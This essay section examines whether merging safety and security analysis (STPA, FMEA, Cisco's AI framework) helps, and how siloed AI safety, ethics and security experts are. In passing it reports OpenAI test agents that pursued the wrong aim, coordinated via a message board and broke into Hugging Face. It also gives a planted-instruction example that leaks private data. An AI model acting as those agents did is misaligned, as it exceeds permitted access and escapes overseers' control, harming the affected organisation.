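Lisova and colleagues ask whether merged methods find hazards and weaknesses at least as well as the separate methods they replace, which is the most important question about merged methods. They also found that the methods rarely allowed for how quickly attacks change. Each new attack may require a software update, and each update may require another safety analysis.

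A larger review, *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), covers 213 publications and finds the same imbalance in what researchers study. They examine how security affects safety much more often than how safety affects security, and conflicts between the two much more often than measures that help both. This leaves little evidence for the argument that joint work saves money by avoiding duplication.

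Leveson is much more confident. She writes that the approach has beaten traditional ones in all of about a hundred comparisons, including some that companies made on their own systems. However, she invented the approach, and her chapter does not list the comparisons. Companies may also be less likely to publicise a trial that went badly.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) provides better evidence. In the experiment, 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement than the older methods but took inexperienced analysts longer. This supports Leveson's claim about software, but the experiment tested only safety analysis, so it does not show what adding security achieves.

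Other studies compare joint methods. Torkildson and colleagues applied three to a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. An extended version of FMEA, which also lists ways to attack each component, was quick but mostly found hazards in single components. STPA and a method based on imagining how people might misuse the system took longer and found more hazards, including some that arose between components. But the researchers used the extended FMEA first, so they knew the ship better when they applied the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

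Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, returned to the same ship. They found that the merged method can overlook attacks that steal information without affecting control, because it concentrates on commands. Adding a diagram of how data moved around the ship revealed five more security threats. They also found more safety risks when they analysed security first, although they had already studied this ship. Their results favour using a specialist security method alongside the merged one, which is closer to the coordinated approach.

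*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* assigned each method to an independent team, which prevented experience with one method from influencing the use of the other. With only one team per method, however, the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of the team. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), which applies the merged method to software updates in cars, cites a comparison suggesting that the choice of method depends on the purpose. In that comparison, the merged method was stronger on organisational causes, while a competing method focused more on what attackers might do.

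A convincing experiment would give some teams a merged method and others separate methods, with the same mix of specialists and the same number of hours. The researchers would plant flaws in a system beforehand and count how many each team found. If separate analyses found half the flaws, merged ones found 65%, and teams using the same method typically varied by 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 28 teams on each side, by the same kind of calculation as for the uplift trials of AI models. With four specialists per team, that comes to 224 people, which would be expensive but feasible for an industry that makes tens of millions of cars a year.

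Even if the merged method found more flaws, that would not prove it was better. Torkildson and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by David Eames and Jonathan Moffett, who feared that merging safety and security analyses would give developers a poorer understanding of their system and could hide the conflicts it was meant to resolve. If separate teams disagree about a cockpit door, they have to take the dispute to somebody senior, but a single team might settle it internally, and the airline's managers might never learn that there had been a choice.

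Participants at the workshop that led to *The Coupling of Safety and Security* also warned against "defining the problems based on our solutions". Analysts who already have a method for finding loss of control may describe every danger as a loss of control. A diagram of Y-12's cameras and guards would not show the priorities that left the cameras broken unless it included the people who decided what to repair first.

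### Joint methods for AI

Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, has tried to cover AI safety and security with one classification. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals an attacker might have, 40 techniques and 112 more detailed variations. A separate list covers 25 kinds of harmful content in user inputs or model outputs. The classification is useful for planning tests because one attack may involve both lists. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction that gets past a chatbot's content filter and also makes the chatbot leak private data.

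Chang and colleagues compare their framework with several others on seven criteria, including content safety, supply chains and multi-agent systems. Theirs is the only one that gets full marks on all seven, but Cisco chose the criteria and did the scoring. Such a comparison shows which subjects a framework covers. To find out whether a framework helps people discover more problems, researchers would have to compare teams that use it with teams that don't.

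The technical list also starts from attackers' goals, which fits poorly with AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Cisco's definition of AI safety includes AI systems behaving reliably and in line with human values, which is much broader than a list of harmful content.

STPA should suit this kind of case better, because it starts from the dangerous state. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. For each part of a simple control loop (the controller, the process it controls, the devices that carry out its commands and the sensors that report back), the paper provides prompts about features of AI that could make that part go wrong. An analyst at the chemical plant could use these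 prompts directly, because the plant has one AI agent controlling one process.

Their only demonstration is an example in which a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They wrote both the prompts and the example, so it shows how to use the framework but not whether other analysts would find more with it. They acknowledge that the framework covers systems in operation, does not deal with alignment, and leaves out groups of interacting agents, systems that modify themselves and systems with no single controller. They regard its use on AI more capable than people as an open question.

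The Hugging Face attack falls under several of these exceptions because it happened during testing, involved many interacting agents, and began with agents pursuing the wrong aim. Even so, a control diagram of the test might have helped OpenAI's staff. Without the monitoring software, the diagram would have shown agents sending commands and very little information coming back to the people in charge. It would probably not have shown the agents' message board, because analysts usually draw the connections that designers intend.

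## Whether separation is the cause and merging the cure

Bringing specialists together takes time and money, and it is worth doing only if their separation causes a large share of the failures. Two recent studies measured how separate some AI researchers are, but neither compared AI safety with cybersecurity and weapons research.

### How separate the researchers are

AI ethics is the field concerned with harm that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination by hiring software. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics, and linked the co-authors. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were within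 one field.

This figure probably leaves out the people most likely to cross between the fields. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors "mixed" if their papers used keywords from both fields, and 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own kind. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

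$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} \approx 0.831$$

This matches the headline figure exactly, and the calculation includes no mixed authors. If the remaining specialists had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. So the separation between specialists is real, but the literature as a whole is less divided than 83.1% suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between the fields.

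Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers rather than their authorship. A language model scored 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how seriously each discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. It put 95.4% in a category the researchers call "disengagement". Only 59 papers built a real connection between the fields, and 32 mainly attacked the other field.

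Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement, but their scores show only that a paper did not discuss it. Someone writing about making an image classifier more reliable may have no reason to mention ethics. The scoring was also uncertain, because the two researchers' scores for a sample agreed only moderately with the model's until they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

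Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found four clusters of topics in peer-reviewed AI safety papers, one of them related to cybersecurity, so the subjects overlap. But a researcher can study attacks on models for years without meeting anyone who defends a company's network. Counting joint papers would be even less reliable for weapons specialists, because people who collaborate on classified projects may leave no public record of it. Evidence about separation between the three communities comes mostly from interviews and past failures.

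### Why engineers left their models undefended

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks that fool a machine-learning model, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. Nearly half had never heard of such attacks, and only one had put any defence in place.

Some interviewees described something very close to a silo. A data scientist at a bank expected the security team to stop any attack, but called that team "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. The bank's clients could send questions to models trained on sensitive financial data, and ordinary security measures do not stop a client from extracting the data through those questions. Other interviewees said that protecting models was the job of the security programmers, the web developers or the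 owner of the company.

Better contact between disciplines would not have removed the other obstacles the interviewees described. Some had no time to build defences. One said adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists. Some defences make a model less accurate, and an analyst in government finance said the security staff would have to adapt, because banks do not want to lose money. The one interviewee who had colleagues expert in both security and machine learning did intelligence work for the military, where attacks were common. That employer had a much stronger reason to care about security, as well as less of a silo.

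The interviews show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are, since Mink and colleagues recruited 21 people through a freelancing website. Larger studies from the same period suggest that motive mattered a good deal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), all 28 organisations interviewed said that securing their AI systems was important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences an organisation used depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target.

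Later research has found similar gaps. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and reported that those with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. The evidence is weak because the sample was so small. Both results were also close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with p-values of 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for machine-learning experience.

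Security staff now have the opposite problem. Many of those interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), who watch company networks for intruders, said they did not understand what language models can do, and one asked who would be responsible if a model made a mistake. Interviewees also said that people stop reviewing a model's work once it has been right for a while. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), industry staff also reported isolated departments and disagreed about who was responsible for an AI system. These studies do not follow the same companies over time, so they cannot show whether separation has grown or shrunk since 2023.

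### Four rival explanations

Commercial speed, weak liability, a shortage of staff and real ignorance could each lead to the same neglected danger as a silo. The earlier test classifies a single decision after the fact as a case of silo, override or ignorance. To find out which cause matters most in general, researchers would have to see what happens when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

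| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | People act as soon as another group's information reaches them, with the same deadlines and budget | An FBI analyst working at the CIA recognised an old cable's importance in 2001 |
| Commercial speed | The same staff handle similar warnings better when no release or deadline is near | Mink's interviewees lacked time, but a government institute that sells no models has also had agents misbehave in tests |
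| Weak liability | Similar companies take more care where the law or their customers make them pay for failures | One of Mink's interviewees took security courses only because clients required them |
| Shortage of staff | Known problems wait in a queue, which shrinks when the company hires | The Pentagon's remaining weapons testers had to cover more weapons after staff cuts |
| Ignorance | Mixed teams with plenty of time still miss the danger | *From antagonisms to synergies* reviewed the research because experts did not yet understand the links between safety and security well |

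The proposed causes also affect one another. A company in a hurry gives its teams less time to talk, and a company that suffers little from its failures has less reason to employ people to connect its teams. In such companies, silos are partly a result of these conditions. If managers merged two teams but kept the same deadlines, the new team might well divide again.

A simple model shows why nobody can say what share of failures silos cause. Let $k$ be the chance that somebody knows about a danger, $s$ the chance that the knowledge reaches the person responsible, and $a$ the chance that this person then acts. The chance that the organisation deals with the danger is

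$$P = k \times s \times a$$

If $k$ and $a$ are each 0.5 and $s$ is 0.4, $P$ is 0.1. Perfect communication would raise $P$ to 0.25, and the organisation would still miss three dangers out of four. If it had already solved the other two problems, the same improvement would raise $P$ from 0.4 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show that removing a silo helps most where people are already well informed and willing to act.

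Understanding also does not always produce agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew them better tended to be more concerned about the risk. The paper suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn these ideas, so concern could lead to familiarity instead.

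### Reasons to keep experts apart

Separate groups can check one another. Two reviewers with the same training and the same manager tend to overlook the same things, which is why the Drell panel wanted the red team challenging a nuclear weapon to exclude anyone who had worked on that weapon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more joint work between AI safety and AI ethics, but they accept that separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute.

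Separation also protects secrets. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking or losing it in a given year. If ten people know it, the chance that it gets out that year is about 1%, but if a merged team of 200 knows it, the chance is about 18%. This is a strong reason not to share what a nuclear weapons designer knows with a whole AI company.

Developing skill also takes time. One of Mink's interviewees could not read enough research to keep up with a specialist in attacks on models, let alone while also doing their own job. A team whose members each know a little about three fields may miss a flaw that a specialist would find quickly.

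Added protection may also make things worse. After the September 11 attacks, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In 2004 Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. A new guard might be working for the terrorists, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers who felt safer might take greater risks.

Sagan illustrated the danger of guards relying on one another with a calculation. Let $e$ be the chance that a single guard stops an attack. If any one guard is enough, a force of $n$ guards succeeds with probability

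$$E = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

Adding guards always helps if each guard's effectiveness, $e$, stays the same. Sagan instead assumed that a lone guard would be 75% effective and that each extra guard would lower every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depends heavily on this assumption, and tried reducing effectiveness by a fixed proportion instead.

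| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody had public data on how much real guards rely on one another, so the choice between these columns was guesswork. Bunn thought Sagan's version implausible, since many sites use large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that six guards are useless. More guards can also work better together, since they are more likely to fight if they think they can win, and a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. But Bunn agreed with the warning and added that guards who work longer hours get tired and that hurried recruitment can mean weaker background checks.

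Sagan's argument applies to experts as well as guards, because someone who knows that another group is also checking may check less carefully. The bank's data scientist did this even though the teams had no formal cooperation. Adding reviewers therefore calls for care, whether they come from a separate department or a joint committee, and one person still has to answer for the whole risk.

### The renamed institutes

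When groups merge, the one with more money or power may decide what the new group works on. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the institute would focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its scope explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech.

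The Center for AI Policy objected that AI can also fail without anyone intending harm, and compared the new focus to checking an aircraft's pilot but not the aircraft. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, called the change a logical next step and argued that a government's main job is to protect its citizens. A reasonable case for the narrower remit is that a small institute cannot study everything, and that closer ties with security agencies give it access to knowledge about weapons and crime that academic researchers lack.

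So far the institute has mostly kept working on malfunctions, despite fears that it would neglect them. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on AI alignment, and two months later it had the largest technical team in the count of AI safety workers described earlier. In 2026 it published a report on agents that misbehaved in tests. It did drop bias from its work, which shows that a change of name can remove a subject as well as relabel one.

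The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a sharper break in tone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre was to work with companies through voluntary agreements, test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assess foreign AI systems. Its joint testing with weapons specialists grew, though officials later reportedly paused its public reports.

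Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, sees the British change as part of a wider merging of AI and cybersecurity policy. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 surprised officials, who tried to fit AI into existing security policies. Muller worries that officials relied on technology companies' picture of the future, which left less room to debate whether a given use of AI was wise.

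Merging research fields raises a similar concern. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety, AI ethics and research on people. One participant said a joint venue's attempts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year". The study also warns of "human-washing", in which AI researchers add a few human subjects to make a project look valid without using the methods properly.

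### Safety absorbed into national security

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. It starts with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered numerical risk analysis. Starr thought experts should calculate how much harm a technology might do, and a democratic society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of ordinary life.

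No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with looser definitions of established terms, which they call "safety revisionism". One example is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers normally start with a limit and use the safety case to show the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for proposing to base its target on the safety case, which lets the developer decide how much danger is acceptable. A defence official who recognises the term could wrongly assume the system has met the usual military standard.

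Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that putting security ahead of safety weakens both. US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in the same passage called for reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that reliability is part of safety engineers' work. They also repeat Khlaaf's earlier warning that commercial models bring their own weaknesses into military systems.

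They are right that a developer should not set the limit for its own product. But safety limits have been set less democratically than their account suggests, since the numerical limits for accidental nuclear explosions came from the chairman of a Pentagon committee. They also dismiss claims about models acting on their own as speculative, which is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Their claim that AI safety proponents are speeding up military use fits Anthropic's decision to supply the Pentagon better than its later refusal to drop its two limits.

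*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a list of priorities for the field of AI security, shows how a merged agenda might look. The researchers interviewed more than 20 leaders and officials, who ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important task. The list also covers threats from AI itself. Working out how AI systems might attack the computers that run them came fifth for cost-effectiveness, and OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack in the month the list appeared. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell services the list recommends. RAND, the research organisation that employs some of the others, had independent reviewers check the recommendations with that in mind.

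### Four ways of joining up

Organisations that want to reduce the harm from separation can merge the groups, exchange staff, practise together or let outsiders investigate. Each option addresses a different failure, and none works well under every rival explanation of the harm.

| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it addresses best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Years of disruption; fewer independent checks; more people who know each secret | Divided responsibility and budgets | Deadlines and incentives |
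| Liaison posts | A few salaries, and careers that neither field may reward | Information that does not reach or make sense to another group | Managers who hear a warning and ignore it |
| Joint exercises | Staff time; findings that an enemy could use | Untested assumptions about who will do what | Dangers that nobody thought to include |
| Outside investigators | Access to secrets, and months of work | Overrides, and causes that insiders have reasons to overlook | The first disaster, which has usually already happened |

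A merger is the only remedy here that gives one manager control of both budgets, but it is the slowest, and politics may decide which groups it includes. The US government combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, partly in response to the September 11 attacks, but left out the CIA and the FBI, whose failure to share information had done the most damage. Congress's auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk government programmes that year, and some of its management problems remained two decades later. At Y-12, putting guards and cameras under one contractor made sense, but the repaired equipment still broke down.

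Liaison posts are much cheaper than merging. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies appoint people inside machine-learning teams to speak up for security. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that government AI safety institutes include specialists in subjects such as chemical weapons, who could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and use classified information to design tests. This would ease part of the marking problem described earlier.

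The FBI and CIA already had liaison posts in 2001, but one liaison kept his suspicions to himself and another had to search the files in her free time. Liaisons therefore need working hours for the job and permission to pass on what they find. Organisations also need more than one, because they lose the connection if their only liaison changes jobs.

Joint exercises test whether people would act on what they know. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks, and Bunn wanted to use the results to compare how guards perform in forces of different sizes. He recommended that independent teams design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they rely too much on one another. Guards are more alert than usual in these exercises because they know the attack is a test. A company could run a similar exercise in which an AI agent leaves its test environment, and see whether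 the safety and security teams each wait for the other to stop it.

Exercises do not change what a manager stands to lose by stopping a profitable project. Outside investigators might, because people who expect someone to examine their decisions have a reason to justify them at the time. But investigators need independent access, which METR lacked at OpenAI. If they must ask the company for permission, they are unlikely to find out why its managers let a test continue.
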